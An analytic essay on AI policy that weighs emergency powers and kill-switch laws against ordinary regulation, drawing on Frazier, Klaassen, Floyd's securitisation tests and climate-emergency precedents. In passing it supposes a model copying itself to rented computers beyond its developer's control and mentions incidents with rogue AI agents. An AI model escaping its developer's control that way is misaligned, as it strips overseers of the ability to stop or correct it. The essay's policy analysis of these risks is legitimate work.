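*The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* (Frazier, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that growing fear of catastrophe from AI threatens to normalise emergency powers before any emergency has happened. That fear is widespread. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. It also criticises lawmakers for leaving unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when.

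Older American emergency powers support the warning. Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue that many have become nearly unlimited and that presidents can use them at will, according to Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026). Frazier's explanation of the cause is less well supported, since the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June without relying on a fear of extinction. His argument fits the California plan better, because Newsom's office justified it partly by warning of catastrophe and loss of control.

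The best reply to Frazier is that governments will act in a crisis anyway, so it is safer to settle the rules first. The June order is good evidence for this. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the order showed officials have enormous power over AI but no coherent law on when they should use it.

Defining a power in law restrains officials only if the law replaces their vaguer powers. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during a labour dispute, partly because Congress had set out other ways to handle strikes. But President George W. Bush secretly bypassed a 1978 law after September 2001, although that law was supposed to be the only way to authorise certain kinds of surveillance inside the United States. Lieu's bill would give homeland security officials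 a new power, and the commerce secretary would presumably keep the one he used in June.

Planning can also prepare a government for the wrong emergency. Mengesha and colleagues note that influenza topped Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, yet preparations for it did not account for the symptomless spread of COVID-19. Of 15 scenarios that American officials once used for national planning, 12 involved terrorism. In a pilot study by Mengesha and colleagues, some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 government capabilities they rated, with no substitute for any of the 12. They treat these results as tentative, but an off switch is not enough if a model has copied itself to rented computers that its developer does not control.

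On balance, the reply is right about the principle, but Frazier and Klaassen are right about the current drafts. A law could make a shutdown order lapse after two weeks unless a judge, not the official who issued it, agreed to extend it. It could also bar officials from using export controls for the same purpose.

### AI as an ordinary regulated risk

Treating AI as an ordinary risk would not rule out strict measures. Senate negotiators have drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further, permanently banning AI "superintelligence" and creating a new cabinet department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

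Sanders's permanent ban might be easier to end than the temporary one in the superintelligence statement, because Congress could repeal Sanders's ban without having to prove anything. People who want the ban to survive a change of government may see that as a defect.

The strongest argument for ordinary law is that people can contest it. Members of Congress are arguing over the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most advanced AI. As introduced, it would have barred states from adding certain duties. By November one of its two sponsors was proposing to keep state laws that give people more protection. Lieu also wants federal rules to be a minimum. The process is slow and dull, but everyone can see who wants what. In California, Newsom has signed laws that create a framework for independent bodies that assess AI systems and a public register of AI auditors, so outsiders will have some way to check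 what companies tell officials.

Ordinary methods can also cover very rare disasters. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) points out that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This would give legislators a figure to debate and revise. It would work better for a cyberattack on the power grid than for extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

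Other governments may also find ordinary regulation easier to accept than emergency measures. In December 2021, 12 of the 15 members of the UN Security Council voted for a resolution treating climate change as a security issue. Russia vetoed it and India voted against it, objecting that the subject belonged in the UN's climate talks. Both had joined the agreement reached at those talks in Glasgow a month earlier. China, which abstained on the resolution, would be essential to any agreement on AI.

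The evidence that ordinary law lasts longer is mixed. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008, which the House of Commons passed by 463 votes to 3, sets five-year limits on emissions. It has outlasted several prime ministers, but in 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it. Emergency powers have often lasted longer than the Act has, and critics usually object to them for that reason.

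### Whether only emergency language moves governments in time

The main objection to ordinary regulation is that it comes too late. The European Union's AI Act took more than five years to get from proposal to enforcement, and AI changes a great deal in that time. On this view, only a claim that survival is at stake will make governments act soon enough.

Many governments have declared a climate emergency, so climate policy offers a test of what emergency language achieves. Britain's House of Commons declared one on 1 May 2019, and in June Parliament set a legal target of net zero emissions by 2050. Work on the target had begun before the declaration. Ministers had asked their advisers about it the previous October, and Parliament adopted it by amending the Climate Change Act 2008. The protests that spring probably helped, mainly by making the advice easier to accept. Canada's House of Commons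 declared a climate emergency on 17 June 2019, and the next day the government approved the expansion of an oil pipeline.

The word "emergency" itself seems to have little effect on the public. In a study of more than 5,000 Americans published in 2024, Wändi Bruine de Bruin and her colleagues found that people who read about a "climate emergency" were no more concerned than people who read about "climate change".

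Tebboth, Redicker and colleagues (2026) ask the same question about nature in *Risks and limits from a securitisation framing of nature and biodiversity crises*, and look to climate change for lessons. Ireland's parliament declared a climate and biodiversity emergency in May 2019, and the most visible result for wildlife was a citizens' assembly. In 2023 the assembly reported that the state had failed to fund and enforce its existing conservation laws. Ordinary diplomacy has a poor record too, since the world fully met none of the 20 biodiversity targets governments set for 2020.

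In California, incidents seem to have moved the governor more than warnings did. Newsom vetoed the 2024 bill even after the 2023 extinction statement, but changed his mind after a few months of incidents involving rogue AI agents. Lieu and Moran acted sooner, since the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated about a week before the Hugging Face disclosure. People who fear a sudden takeover will reply that the first serious incident could be the last, which is a good reason to prepare laws early. The earlier warnings did help with that, because they left Newsom a rejected bill to return to. But he asked the legislature for an ordinary law within 30 days, which shows that governments can act quickly without suspending their usual rules.

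### Floyd's tests for starting and stopping

Floyd's *The Morality of Security* sets conditions under which going beyond those rules is justified. The threat to survival must be real, the thing under threat must deserve protection, and those acting must sincerely intend to protect it. They must also expect to do more good than harm, and to have a better chance of success than they would with less harmful methods.

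Humanity deserves protection, but experts disagree about how real the threat from AI is. A government that talked about extinction while mainly trying to beat China would fail the test of sincerity. The most useful test for AI is whether a less harmful method would work, because officials would have to explain what an emergency power could do that a law could not. An order to stop a system that is attacking hospitals might easily pass this test. A secret procedure for reviewing new models would be harder to justify, since drug regulators manage with published rules.

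Floyd says that justified emergency measures must end once officials have neutralised the threat, and that unjustified ones must end immediately. She would also like officials to announce the end publicly, despite Behnke's objection to such announcements. When the threat is extinction, it may never be possible to show that officials have neutralised it.

Her comparison with less harmful methods can also serve as an exit test. If independent auditors and incident reports began to catch dangerous systems as reliably as an emergency power did, the power would no longer be justified, even if the danger had not shrunk. A legislature could check this by giving the auditors models with known faults and counting how many of the faults they found.
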